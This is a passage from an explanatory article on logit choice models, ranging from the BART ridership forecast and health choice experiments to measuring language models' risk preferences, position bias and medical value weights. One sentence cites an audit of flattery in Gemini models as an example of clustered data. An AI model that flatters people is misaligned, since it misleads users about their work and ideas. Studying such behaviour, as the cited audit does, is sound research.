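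|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART, reached by bus or car | 4.8% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5% | 0.6% | – | – |

The model predicted that 12.3% of workers would use BART, but only 6.8% did. It overpredicted walking to a station by 6.9 percentage points, more than the total excess of 5.5 points, and underpredicted the other ways of reaching BART. Only four people in the sample walked to a station. Train then removed those four people from the sample and the walking option from everyone's choices, to see how well the model predicted the rest. This calculation is legitimate under IIA, but nobody could have known to make it before BART service began.

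The recalculated BART share is 6.3%, against an actual 6.2%. The table in McFadden's Nobel lecture has the same shares as the recalculation for every way of travelling, and it covers 631 people, the number left in Train's sample after the removal. The famous forecast therefore seems to leave out the option the model got most wrong. McFadden doesn't mention the removal in the lecture, though he does say that the group overestimated people's willingness to use BART.

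Train considered three explanations for the error, including IIA and the borrowed constant. IIA was probably not the main cause. Buses and trains are similar, so a model with IIA might exaggerate their combined share, but two models without IIA still overpredicted public transport by 22% and 35%, compared with 37% for the logit model. When Train estimated the model again with data from after the opening, the constant for walking to BART was significantly lower than the one for walking to a bus, so something the model didn't record discouraged people from walking to BART.

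Train also found a fault in the data. Walks to the bus were on average 1.78 times as long in the data from before the opening as in the data from after it, although the bus network had hardly changed. The later figures came from a computer simulation of the network that planners expected for 1980, which had many more bus lines. The adjustment to 1975 took out the extra lines but did not lengthen the walks. This probably explains why the model still predicted too many bus passengers after the removal. Train called his conclusions tentative, and McFadden later wrote that "to some extent, we were right for the wrong reasons".

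Even the recalculated match was partly due to chance. The 6.3% forecast had a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so any result from about 1% to 11% would have been compatible with it, and the lecture describes the group as lucky. The model's predictions for individuals are better evidence for it. The lecture's figures imply that the model gave the 39 people who took BART an average probability of 29% of doing so, and everyone else an average of 5%.

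The model also did better than the official forecast. Train's uncorrected 12.3% was 5.5 percentage points too high, while the official 15% was more than 8 points too high. BART had expected 258,500 riders in 1975 and got 131,400. This supports McFadden's view that models of individual travellers can beat the older methods, but it gives little reason to expect a logit model to forecast a new railway's share to within a percentage point. Thirty years after BART opened, another article in Access Magazine said that few later forecasts for rail systems elsewhere had come close, although McFadden's models were available to the forecasters.

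### Do people do what they choose in an experiment?

McFadden concluded from BART that forecasters should ask people about hypothetical choices. They can use the answers to estimate a constant for a train that nobody has ridden. But the forecast's accuracy then depends on whether people do what they said they would, a question that also arises when researchers test AI systems.

Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018), in *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, looked for studies that had compared predicted choices with actual ones. They found only eight published up to August 2015, on choices such as vaccination, testing for sexually transmitted infections and where to give birth. Internal checks, such as a menu with a dominated option, were much more common. About half of the health choice experiments published in 2015 included one.

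Six of the eight studies had enough data to pool. The researchers evaluated the predictions as they would a medical test, using sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of correct predictions among people who took up a service, and specificity is the share among people who declined it.

| Measure | Pooled estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 88% | 81% to 92% |
| Specificity | 34% | 23% to 46% |
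| Area under the curve (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.64 |

The experiments identified most of the people who took up a service, but wrongly predicted that two thirds of those who declined would also take it up. Quaife and colleagues call the predictions moderately informative. Overall, 75% of the 844 predictions were correct. Together, these figures imply that roughly three quarters of the people took up what they were offered, so predicting that everyone would accept would have been right about as often.

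The errors would matter much more for an unpopular service. If only 20% of people would really accept it and the same error rates applied, the experiment would predict an uptake of 0.20 × 88% + 0.80 × 66%, or about 70%. The error rates might well differ for such a service. Many of the studies also didn't observe the real choices of everyone who had answered, so if people who accepted were easier to follow up, the pooled figures overstate how well experiments predict.

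Six pooled studies are a small sample, and *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments* (Quaife, de Bekker-Grob and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the search to July 2024. One of the larger individual tests, *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?*, used six experiments, with 1,200 respondents on flu vaccination and 1,200 on bowel cancer screening. It randomly varied the number of options per menu to test whether the menus had to resemble the real decision. According to ISPOR's *Can Discrete Choice Experiment Technique Predict Real-World Healthcare Decisions?* (2019), the experiments could predict real choices if the model allowed both tastes and scale to differ between people.

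Five characteristics consistently helped to explain those differences: sex, skill with numbers, decision-making style, attitude to the vaccine or screening, and previous experience with it. The last two need careful interpretation. Someone who had a flu jab last year will probably have one this year, so a model that includes past vaccination can predict her choice well even if its weights on effectiveness and side effects are wrong.

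### Hypothetical bias

Hypothetical bias is economists' term for the gap between what people choose in a survey and what they choose in reality. Quaife and colleagues list several possible causes. The menus may leave out something that matters in real life, respondents may not have settled preferences, or they may answer strategically, for instance by understating what they would pay for a public service in the hope of getting it cheaply.

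Most measurements of this bias come from willingness-to-pay studies outside health. Quaife and colleagues report that the median bias in these studies ranges from 25% to 300%. Someone who would really pay $4 for something would say $5 with a 25% overstatement and $16 with a 300% overstatement. Many of these studies asked people to name an amount rather than choose between options, so the figures may not apply to choice experiments.

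Researchers have tried to reduce the bias by making answers more consequential, for example by telling respondents that a real decision will depend on what they say. They have also tried "cheap talk", a short script warning that people tend to overstate what they would pay. Both remedies have had mixed results.

The effect of the bias on the estimates depends on where it enters the utility function. Suppose an experiment predicts that 70% of people will accept an offer, but only 20% do. If the only problem is that respondents say yes too readily, the constant for accepting is too high by ln(0.7/0.3) − ln(0.2/0.8), or 2.23. The analyst can subtract this without changing willingness to pay for any attribute. But respondents may also give too little weight to a price that they will never be charged. If that halves the cost coefficient, every estimate of willingness to pay doubles.

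A single uptake figure fits either account. Real choices at two or more prices would help to tell the two accounts apart, but as *Stated choice for transportation demand management models* points out, there are no real decisions to calibrate against when the option is new.

### A forecast tested by a randomised trial

In the BART test, anything else that changed between the surveys could have made the forecast more or less accurate. A randomised trial avoids this problem, because outside events affect the treatment and control groups alike. Mexico's PROGRESA programme, which paid grants to poor families whose children attended school, provided such a trial by starting the payments earlier in randomly chosen villages.

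Wolpin and Todd (2006), in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, modelled how parents decide about having children and sending them to school. Like Rust's model of engine replacement, theirs includes the later consequences of each choice. They estimated the model using only data from before the programme began, used it to predict the effect of the grants, and compared the prediction with the effect measured in the trial.

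No family in the data had received a grant, but families had faced different wages for child labour. Suppose a family has 300 pesos a week, its child could earn 100, and the grant for attending school is 30. The family then has 330 pesos if the child goes to school and 400 if the child works. A family without a grant that has 330 pesos and whose child could earn 70 faces the same two amounts. An analyst who knows how schooling varies with income and children's wages can therefore predict the grant's effect, as long as families treat grant money like any other money.

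Wolpin and Todd reported that the predicted effects tracked the experimental ones. This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because the model had to predict the response to a policy that its data didn't contain. They then simulated other subsidies that no trial had tested. The model's success with one grant makes those simulations more credible, especially for subsidies similar to the one tested.

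*Education Choices in Mexico* instead uses the same randomised trial to estimate the effect of the grant separately from that of the child's wage. It argues that an extra peso may matter more to a family when the child is at school than when the child is working, so a grant need not have the same effect as an equal cut in the child's wage. Estimating the grant's effect separately makes the model more flexible, but the trial can no longer serve as an independent test of that estimate.

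### Correct forecasts and welfare

Even a model that passes all these tests may be wrong about whether a policy makes people better off. Take the commuter with the invented weights of 0.08 per minute and 0.20 per dollar, and the city that opens a train line. Suppose the forecast is exactly right, and 51% of commuters drive, 31% take the train and 19% take the bus.

One analyst believes the random terms are real advantages and drawbacks, such as a station next door or a bad knee. The value of the menu is then the log-sum, and adding the train raises it from 1.313 to 1.680. Dividing this gain by 0.20 gives the new line a value of about $1.84 per trip.

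Another analyst believes that the random terms are momentary mistakes, so commuters benefit only from systematic utility, which is 1.0 for the car, 0.5 for the train and 0 for the bus. Before the line opens, 73% of commuters drive, and the average benefit is 0.73. Afterwards, 51% drive and 31% take the train, so the average benefit is 0.51 × 1.0 + 0.31 × 0.5, or 0.66. On this view, the line makes the average commuter about 35 cents worse off per trip, because it leads more people to give up the car by mistake than it stops from taking the bus by mistake.

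Both analysts use the same coefficients and predict the same probabilities on every menu, so checking their forecasts against commuters' choices cannot show which of them is right. To decide whether the line was worth opening, the city would need other evidence, such as whether train passengers who see accurate times and fares for all three trips still choose the train.

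## Running a choice experiment on an AI system

A researcher can offer a language model the commuter's trips, or any other menu, and fit the same formula to its answers. Questions cost little to ask, and if each one opens a new session, the model carries nothing over from one menu to the next. But the researcher has to settle who is choosing and why the answers vary at all, which someone surveying commuters can take for granted.

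### Specifying the chooser

A product name such as GPT-4o covers several versions that may choose differently. Buchanan and Foster therefore recorded the exact identifier of each model, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. However, their identifier for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ends in "latest". A developer can redirect such a name to a newer model, so someone who repeats the experiment later may test a different model.

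The chooser being tested also includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. A hospital that wants to know how its assistant weighs risks should therefore test it with the hospital's own system prompt. Some prompts also supply a persona. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), models answer questions about a user who "consistently prefers the stable option at equal expected value". Answers to such a prompt show how well the model applies the description, but give little evidence of what it would choose without one.

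A system prompt doesn't always have the effect its wording suggests. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked models to rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They then gave each model its own ranking as a system prompt and presented it with dilemmas. Choices moved closer to the ranking in a few models but further from it in many others, including the Claude models.

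Even neutral text may affect a model's choices. The largest shift in *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) was 7.9 percentage points towards remote work, after models read neutral passages on the topic. The 95% interval runs from −2.2 to 16.6, so the shift could be due to chance, but keeping the surrounding text the same for every menu easily avoids the problem.

All the answers a researcher collects from one version of a model with one prompt come from a single chooser. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns against treating them as the answers of different people. A thousand answers from GPT-4o are like a thousand choices by one commuter, so they can't show how much language models differ from each other.

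### Forced answers, free answers and reasoning

Buchanan and Foster's prompt ends with "I choose Option", and the model has to continue with A or B. This produces a choice on every menu, but it doesn't show whether the model would have declined to choose if it could. Mahajan and colleagues asked 24 models to compare two values and also let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". Between 48% and 100% of the answers were neutral, depending on the model.

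Rankings based on the remaining firm answers agreed better with the models' forced choices in the dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the dilemmas allowed neutral answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because few firm choices were left to rank.

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found a much smaller effect in tests of social bias, where adding a neutral option rarely changed the split among firm answers by more than 5 percentage points. The two findings are compatible because the split can stay the same even when too few firm answers remain to rank 16 values.

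Models also don't always use an opt-out when they should. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), four models could answer "none of the above". No model did so when one of the listed options was correct. When no listed option was correct, three models chose the opt-out 56% to 61% of the time and Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose it 3% of the time. A researcher who wants to know both whether a model declines to choose and which option it picks when it must can ask twice, first with a neutral answer and then without one, as in the medical experiments that let patients refuse both treatments before making them pick.

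The researcher also decides whether the model may reason in writing before it answers. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote a series of seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. A consistent model should choose an outcome at least as often after each improvement. When reasoning was switched on, the share of series that passed this test rose from 41% to 59% for GPT-5.4, from 54% to 74% for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, and from 25% to 58% for Nano, the smallest version.

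Direct answers have a different advantage. When the model answers with a single token, the researcher can calculate the choice probabilities exactly from the token scores.

### Why sampling from token scores gives a logit model

Before each token, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Machine learning researchers call these scores "logits", although, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes, what corresponds to the logit model of choice is the softmax formula that turns them into probabilities. Write u(i) for the score of token i and T for the temperature. The program then picks token i with probability

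P(i) = exp(u(i)/T) / (sum of exp(u(j)/T) over the vocabulary)

Now take a chooser with random utility

U(i) = u(i) + T · e(i)

where the e(i) are independent standard Gumbel terms. Dividing every utility by T doesn't change which one is highest, so this is the ordinary logit model with u/T as systematic utility, and its choice probabilities are the softmax probabilities above. The temperature is therefore the spread of the random term. A program can even sample in this way, by adding fresh Gumbel noise to every score and taking the highest total. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that doing this at every step gives whole texts the same probabilities as ordinary sampling at temperature T.

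If only the labels A and B count as answers, the rest of the vocabulary cancels:

P(A, given that the answer is A or B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))/T))

With a score gap of 1.5, the model picks A 82% of the time at temperature 1, 68% at temperature 2 and 95% at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches 0, it picks A every time.

Two practical details can spoil the match with the logit formula. Many vocabularies contain several tokens for the same label, such as "A" with and without a space in front, so the researcher has to add up their probabilities, which makes the label's combined score a log-sum of the separate scores. Many programs also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the two usual rules, which keep only the k most probable tokens (top-k) or the smallest set whose total probability exceeds a threshold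 p (top-p). A discarded token has a probability of zero, which the logit formula never gives, and Buchanan and Foster switched off this discarding step.

The result is an identity about sampling, so it holds for any scores. If a program scored A and B by scrambling the letters of the prompt, its answers would also follow the logit formula exactly, with those scores as "utilities", but nobody would say that the program had preferences about portfolios. On a single menu, the scores always provide a utility that fits, so no choice from that menu could be evidence against that utility.

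The claim that a model has a stable utility concerns what happens to the scores when the prompt changes. For a stable utility V, the score of an option should be

u(i) = κ · V(i) + (a number that is the same for every option on the menu)

with the same V and the same positive κ on every menu. Nothing in the softmax formula requires this. The score of a portfolio could change when the portfolio moves from first to second place, or when a third one joins the menu. IIA holds within one prompt by arithmetic, but a longer menu is a new prompt with new scores.

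The identity also applies to one token at a time. If the model reasons first, the probability of A is an average over everything it might have written:

P(A) = sum over possible reasoning texts of P(text) · P(A | text)

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, its choice probabilities have the form of a mixed logit, with reasoning texts in place of commuters with different tastes. Suppose that half of the texts lead to log-odds of +4 for A and half to −4. The model then answers A half the time, although once the reasoning is written, one of the two answers has a 98% probability. Doubling the temperature also changes which texts the model writes, so it no longer simply halves the coefficients.

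### The portfolio experiment

Buchanan and Foster tested the idea of a stable utility in June 2026 on twelve models that answered without extended reasoning. Seven were open models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, whose token scores anyone can read, and five were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers gave each model menus of two portfolios, described only by their expected annual return and standard deviation, and told it to choose the one it preferred. They did not specify whose money it was or how much risk the owner could bear, because they wanted to see what the models do without those instructions.

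The portfolios had returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. To estimate risk aversion, the researchers used a D-optimal design to select 680 menus for the open models and 400 for the closed ones. They excluded pairs in which one portfolio dominated the other and showed every menu in both orders. For an open model, one calculation per presentation gave the exact score gap between A and B. For a closed model, the researchers asked 20 times per presentation at temperature 1, for a total of 16,000 choices per model, and estimated the coefficients by maximum likelihood.

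Both orders are necessary because language models often favour a label or a place on the menu. Suppose that portfolio X is option A and portfolio Y is option B, and the score of A exceeds the score of B by 1.5. After the researcher swaps the portfolios, the score of A is still higher, by 0.5. If the position effect is the same in both orders, then

preference for X + position effect = 1.5

−(preference for X) + position effect = 0.5

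Adding the equations and halving gives a position effect of 1.0 in favour of A. Subtracting and halving gives a preference of 0.5 in favour of X. At temperature 1, the model would choose X 82% of the time when X is option A and 38% of the time when X is option B. Without the position effect, it would choose X 62% of the time.

Researchers often average the two observed shares, but this gives 60%, which corresponds to a preference of only 0.4. The shortfall grows with the position effect. If the effect were 4 instead of 1, the average would be 51%, and the researcher would conclude that the model was almost indifferent. Pooling commuters with different tastes flattens the estimate in the same way. Randomising the order prevents the position effect from favouring X or Y, but the researcher has to include position in the logit model to recover the strength of the preference.

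*DIAL* (2026) gives each language model that judges pairs of answers its own term for the effect of presentation order, following a method that Davidson and Beaver published in 1977. Researchers can separate this effect from the preferences only if the order varies enough. If X always appears before Y, they cannot distinguish a preference for X from a preference for whichever answer comes first.

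The effect also can't be removed with one fixed correction, because it varies between studies and between sets of menus. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports that a model comparing political statements in both orders leaned towards the second statement in one study and had almost no lean in another. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, the average effect for Qwen 3 (8B) changed sign, from 0.30 on the D-optimal menus to −0.97 on randomly selected ones. Showing every menu in both orders still works, because it only requires the effect to be equal in the two orders of the same menu.

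In menus of more than two options, a single swap is not enough to balance the effect of position. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) proposes showing each option equally often in each position. Labels can also affect choices, and *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) separated their effect from that of position by reversing the numbering of the options. In menus of up to 160 options, the models still favoured the early positions, so position mattered more than number.

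### Six tests of consistency

Before estimating risk aversion, Buchanan and Foster tested whether the choices could come from one stable utility function. They averaged each test's results over many menus to get an index between 0 and 1.

| Test | What the model sees | What an index of 1 means | Range over the twelve models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All the pairs | The model always answers with an offered label | 0.758 to 1 |
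| Reflexivity | The same portfolio as both A and B | It picks A and B equally often | 0 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | One portfolio with a higher return and less risk than the other | The better portfolio is always the likelier choice | 1 for every model |
| Transitivity | Three portfolios in three separate pairs | It never prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X | 0.857 to 1 |
| Continuity | A fixed portfolio against one that improves step by step | The preference switches from one to the other on the way | 1 for every model |
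| IIA | A pair with and without a third portfolio that is worse than both | The odds between the first two stay the same | 0.122 to 0.920 |

Every model always satisfied dominance. This shows that the models respond to the numbers and treat return as good and risk as bad, but the test doesn't require them to trade one off against the other. The continuity test is also lenient, because a model whose preference jumped between two steps would still pass.

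Transitivity is a more demanding test. The lowest index, 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, means that one in seven of the relevant triples formed a cycle. Some of these cycles may be due to chance, because the researchers had to estimate this model's probabilities from 25 answers per menu, and a sample that small can easily reverse the order of two options that the model chooses almost equally often.

Identical portfolios produced the most extreme results. The reflexivity index is twice the share of the less popular label, so the best value, 0.836, corresponds to a split of about 58 to 42. Six of the twelve models had an index below 0.01, so each chose the same label almost every time. Buchanan and Foster argue that this has no economic consequence, because the model gets the same portfolio either way.

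Their other results show that the bias does matter when the portfolios differ. They counted how often an open model picked the same label in both orders of a menu, which meant that position determined its choice of portfolio. This never happened in 1,260 pairs where one portfolio dominated, but it happened in 14% of the pairs with a real trade-off between return and risk, and in 42% of the pairs that the researchers had matched to be about equally attractive. Choices between such closely matched portfolios also give an analyst the most information about the coefficients.

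Asking four small open models to explain their reasoning before choosing increased the position effect in all four. In Llama 3.1 (8B) it rose from 0.17 to 2.63. Reasoning also increased the weight on return in every model, but the position effect grew faster. Ajayi and colleagues' finding that reasoning makes choices more consistent therefore doesn't extend to every kind of consistency.

IIA failed most clearly. The third portfolio was worse than both others, like the taxi that made driving more popular. Gemma 4 (31B) had an index of 0.122, which on a single menu corresponds to a change of 2.7 in the log-odds, enough to turn an even split into 94 to 6. Llama 3.1 (8B) had the best index, 0.920, which corresponds to a change of 0.16, or a split of 54 to 46.

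Part of this contrast comes from scale. One percentage point of return raises the score by 1.48 in Gemma 4 but by only 0.039 in Llama 3.1 (8B), so the same disturbance in utility changes Gemma's log-odds far more. Dividing the changes by these weights converts them to about 1.8 points of return for Gemma and 4.2 for Llama. The conversion is rough because the indices are averages over many menus, but it reverses the order of the two models.

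Scale seems to explain the failures of IIA better than position bias does, although twelve models are too few to settle the matter. Across those models, the correlation between the IIA index and the logarithm of the weight on return is about −0.64. Buchanan and Foster suggest that position bias is the explanation because the position-bias and IIA indices "covary strongly", but the correlation between the two in their published results is only about 0.24. Gemma 2 treats identical portfolios fairly evenly and does badly on IIA, while Ministral 3 treats them unevenly and does well.

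### Every model was risk averse

The researchers then fitted the utility function

V = μ − β · R

where μ is the expected return in per cent and R is the average squared return, which equals the variance plus μ². A positive β means risk aversion. The score gap between two portfolios is κ times the difference in V, so κ is the weight on return and β comes from a ratio of coefficients that doesn't depend on the scale.

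All twelve estimates of β were positive, ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B), almost a fourfold difference. For example, a portfolio with a 14% return and a 40% standard deviation has 4 points more return than one with 10% and 30%, and its R is higher by 796. Based on the estimated values of κ and β, with the position effect removed, Qwen would choose the riskier portfolio 62% of the time at temperature 1 and Ministral 38% of the time. Two customers who gave these models the same instruction could therefore end up with different investments.

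The estimates also depend on the question's wording. The researchers repeated the experiment on the open models with two other versions, one that listed the figures compactly and one that replaced "options" with "portfolios" and "choose" with "select".

| Model | β, main wording | β, compact list | β, changed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
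| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |

Qwen and Gemma 4 hardly changed. Llama went from strongly risk averse to almost neutral when given a compact list, and Ministral fell from the highest β of the seven open models to the middle. The finding that every model is risk averse is robust, since β stayed positive under all three wordings. The fourfold range is much less robust, because two of the highest estimates depend on one wording.

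Buchanan and Foster also tested their method on a model whose utility they had chosen. They fine-tuned, or further trained, Llama 3.1 (8B) until its score gaps matched the formula for a given β, once with a nearly risk-neutral target of 0.0001 and once with a more risk-averse target of 0.0045. On menus that the models had not seen in training, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. They report that both targets lie within the 95% intervals, but each estimate misses its target by more than three of its own standard errors. The misses are tiny in practice, and the test shows that the method can recover a stable utility where one exists.

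The training objective also penalised position bias and sensitivity to a third portfolio. Reflexivity rose from 0.836 to about 0.99 in both models. IIA improved to 0.948 for the risk-neutral target but fell from 0.920 to 0.800 for the other target. The risk-neutral model trained on an earlier objective without these penalties followed the utility formula almost perfectly on pairs, with an R-squared of 0.9997, yet its IIA index was 0.355. A nearly perfect fit on pairs is therefore weak evidence of how a model will choose from a larger menu.

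### Where the randomness comes from

For the commuter, the random term covers both her changing moods and whatever the analyst failed to record. In a language model the two come apart. The utility of an option is

U(i) = κ · V(i) + r(i) + T · e(i)

where r(i) is the part of the score that the utility formula doesn't explain, including effects of position and wording. It stays the same each time the researcher repeats an identical prompt, like the commuter's bad knee. The last term is sampling noise, which the program draws afresh for every answer and whose spread the researcher sets. Asking again averages out the sampling noise but leaves r(i) untouched, and only new menus or new wordings show how large r(i) is.

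At temperature 0 the sampling noise disappears. Small differences in computation can still occasionally change an answer, but asking the same question again adds almost no information. A score gap of 0.1 now produces the same answer as a gap of 5, so if some set of weights fits every answer, the researcher can only put bounds on the weights, as with Elena's choices. If no set of weights fits every answer, the researcher can still estimate a logit model, but the coefficients then measure utility relative to the spread of r(i) across menus. They can't be compared with coefficients from temperature 1, although their ratios may be.

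*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises researchers not to lower the temperature just to reduce noise. In Miller's example, a model's probabilities of giving a certain answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Lowering the temperature to 0 rounds each probability to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. Suppose a researcher can collect 1,000 answers and wants to estimate the average share of menus on which a model takes the safer portfolio, with the probabilities spread in the same way.

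| Design | True standard error of the share |
|---|---|
| 1,000 menus, one answer each, temperature 1 | 1.6 points |
| 50 menus, 20 answers each, temperature 1 | 4.3 points |
| 50 menus, 20 answers each, temperature 0 | 7.1 points |

An analyst who treated the 1,000 answers as independent would report 1.6 points for all three designs. To correct this, the analyst can first average the answers to each menu and then calculate the standard error from the 50 averages. An equivalent approach uses the design effect, for which *GYROval* (2026) gives the formula

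design effect = 1 + ρ · (n − 1)

where n is the number of answers per menu and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same menu. The true variance is the naive one multiplied by this factor. At temperature 0, ρ is close to 1, so 20 answers count as one. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Gemini models, 8,830 responses came from only 350 prompts. The correlation was 0.171 and the design effect 5.15, so the responses were worth about 1,716 independent ones, and the published intervals were 2.3 times too narrow.

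Repeats are still useful when the researcher can't read the token scores and needs the probabilities for particular menus, as in the transitivity test. If the scores are available and the model answers directly, one calculation per menu replaces any number of repeats.

Standard errors calculated across menus don't account for the effect of the prompt's wording, because every menu uses the same wording. For Ministral's β, the standard error was 0.0003, but changing the wording moved the estimate by 0.0070, more than twenty times as much. A researcher who wants an estimate that holds beyond one prompt has to write many wordings, assign them to menus at random, and treat both the wordings and the menus as samples from those that could have been used.

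## Two medical studies that infer an AI system's priorities

Buchanan and Foster knew the attributes of every portfolio exactly, because they had written the returns and standard deviations into the prompt. Medical decisions are harder to describe in numbers. Someone has to judge whether holding a psychiatric patient against his will violates his autonomy, and the best decision also depends on risks that the model has to estimate. Of two studies from 2026, one addresses the first difficulty by labelling the options with the ethical principles at stake, and the other addresses the second by collecting the model's probability estimates before estimating its priorities.

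### Fifty dilemmas and four principles

Medical ethicists often use four principles: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly). The principles often conflict, and the framework deliberately doesn't rank them. In *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called VALUEPRISM to estimate how language models weigh the principles in practice. It has 50 cases, each describing a patient and offering two incompatible recommendations. In one case, a very premature baby has severe bleeding in the brain, and the clinicians must either continue intensive care or remove the breathing tube and provide comfort care. The parents want treatment to continue, but several clinicians think the procedures are disproportionate.

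GPT-5.2, one of the models tested, drafted the cases and tagged each option as promoting, violating or being neutral towards each principle. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts and kept 50, editing 24 of these and changing the tags in 18. Rules ensured that every case involved a trade-off. For example, no case could have one option that only promoted principles and another that only violated them. This serves the same purpose as excluding dominated options from a choice experiment.

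In January 2026 the researchers gave every case to 12 models ten times each, at temperature 1. They told each model to act as an experienced physician and recommend one of the two options. The models answered in free text, and a smaller model extracted the recommendation from each answer. Twenty-five physicians in the United States, mostly recruited through academic medical centres, answered each case once.

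The physicians often disagreed, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option got more than 70% of their votes. Each model, by contrast, answered a given case nearly the same way each time. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in about 80% of the cases, and its answers were hardly more varied on the cases that divided the physicians. When the researchers dropped the instruction to choose, 99% of the models' answers still recommended one of the two options.

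Rewording the cases also had little effect. In a test of three models, fewer than 9% of answers differed from a model's usual recommendation after a paraphrase, compared with 3% when the text stayed the same. Reversing the meaning of the value-laden phrases, such as by having the patient prefer the other treatment, raised the share to 23%. The models therefore responded to the content of the cases, but most recommendations stayed the same even after a reversal.

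### Attributing choices to tagged values

To estimate the weights, Chandak and colleagues score a tag as +1 if the option promotes a principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it is neutral. They then subtract the second option's scores from the first's. In one of their cases, holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. Suppose that the alternative is to discharge him, with the following invented tags:

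| Principle | Involuntary hold | Discharge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Beneficence | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Nonmaleficence | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Justice | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The last column is the difference vector. The four principles are the attributes in an ordinary logit model, so the log-odds of recommending the hold are

−2 × w(autonomy) + w(beneficence) + 2 × w(nonmaleficence) − w(justice)

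With invented weights of 0.8 for autonomy, 0.4 for beneficence, 0.5 for nonmaleficence and 0.2 for justice, this comes to −0.4, and the probability of a hold is 40%. The researchers estimate the weights by maximum likelihood, separately for each model, each physician and the physicians' pooled votes.

The model has no constant for the first option. Chandak and colleagues considered one unnecessary because they had randomised which recommendation came first when constructing the cases. But the prompt kept that order in all ten repeats, while each physician got a new random order. Randomisation makes it unlikely that a habit of picking the first option consistently favours one principle, but ignoring position can still make the estimated weights too small, as in the portfolio example.

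The tags lose a lot of information. A brief delay in telling a patient something and a month of confinement could both count as −1 for autonomy. The model may also respond to something that has no tag. For example, if it simply prefers intensive treatment, and the benchmark usually tags intensive treatment as promoting beneficence, the estimate will show a high weight on beneficence.

Chandak and colleagues also tested whether each model and physician gives the four principles equal weight. They rejected equal weights for 10 of the 12 models and 11 of the 25 physicians. These counts aren't comparable, because the test treats a model's ten answers to a case as independent. If a model always repeats itself, its test statistic is exactly ten times what it would be with one answer per case. For example, a statistic of 50 is well above the 5% threshold of 7.81, but with one answer per case it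 would be 5, which is below the threshold.

### From weights to percentages

The estimated weights can be any size and can be negative. To compare choosers, Chandak and colleagues convert each chooser's weights into four percentages that add up to 100, which they call a value profile. The conversion uses the softmax formula:

share of principle v = exp(w(v)/T) / (sum of exp(w/T) over the four principles)

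They set T, a fixed number in the conversion, to 0.262. T is unrelated to the temperature at which the models generate their answers.

They measure the distance between two profiles by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with no overlap. To judge whether a model is unusual, they compare its distance from the pooled physicians with individual physicians' distances from their colleagues. When they repeatedly resampled the panel, 95 per cent of the physicians' distances were below 0.147.

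| Chooser | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice | Distance from pooled physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled physicians | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% | 0.128 |
| Kimi K2 | 6.9% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 17.7% | 0.149 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 12.8% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 39.1% | 0.150 |
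| Grok 4 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% | 0.167 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% | 0.176 |

The last four models' shares for autonomy, 6.1% to 12.8%, are below the lowest share of any individual physician, 16.7%, though two are only just below it. The other eight models are within the physicians' range. Chandak and colleagues worry more about deployment than about any single profile, because a patient can ask another doctor for a second opinion, but a hospital that adopts one model applies the same priorities to every patient.

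However, the percentages depend on the scale of the logit weights as well as on priorities. Only the ratios of the weights are independent of the scale, and the softmax formula uses their differences, which grow with it. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, applies the paper's formula to the invented weights from the psychiatric case, then to the same weights halved and doubled.

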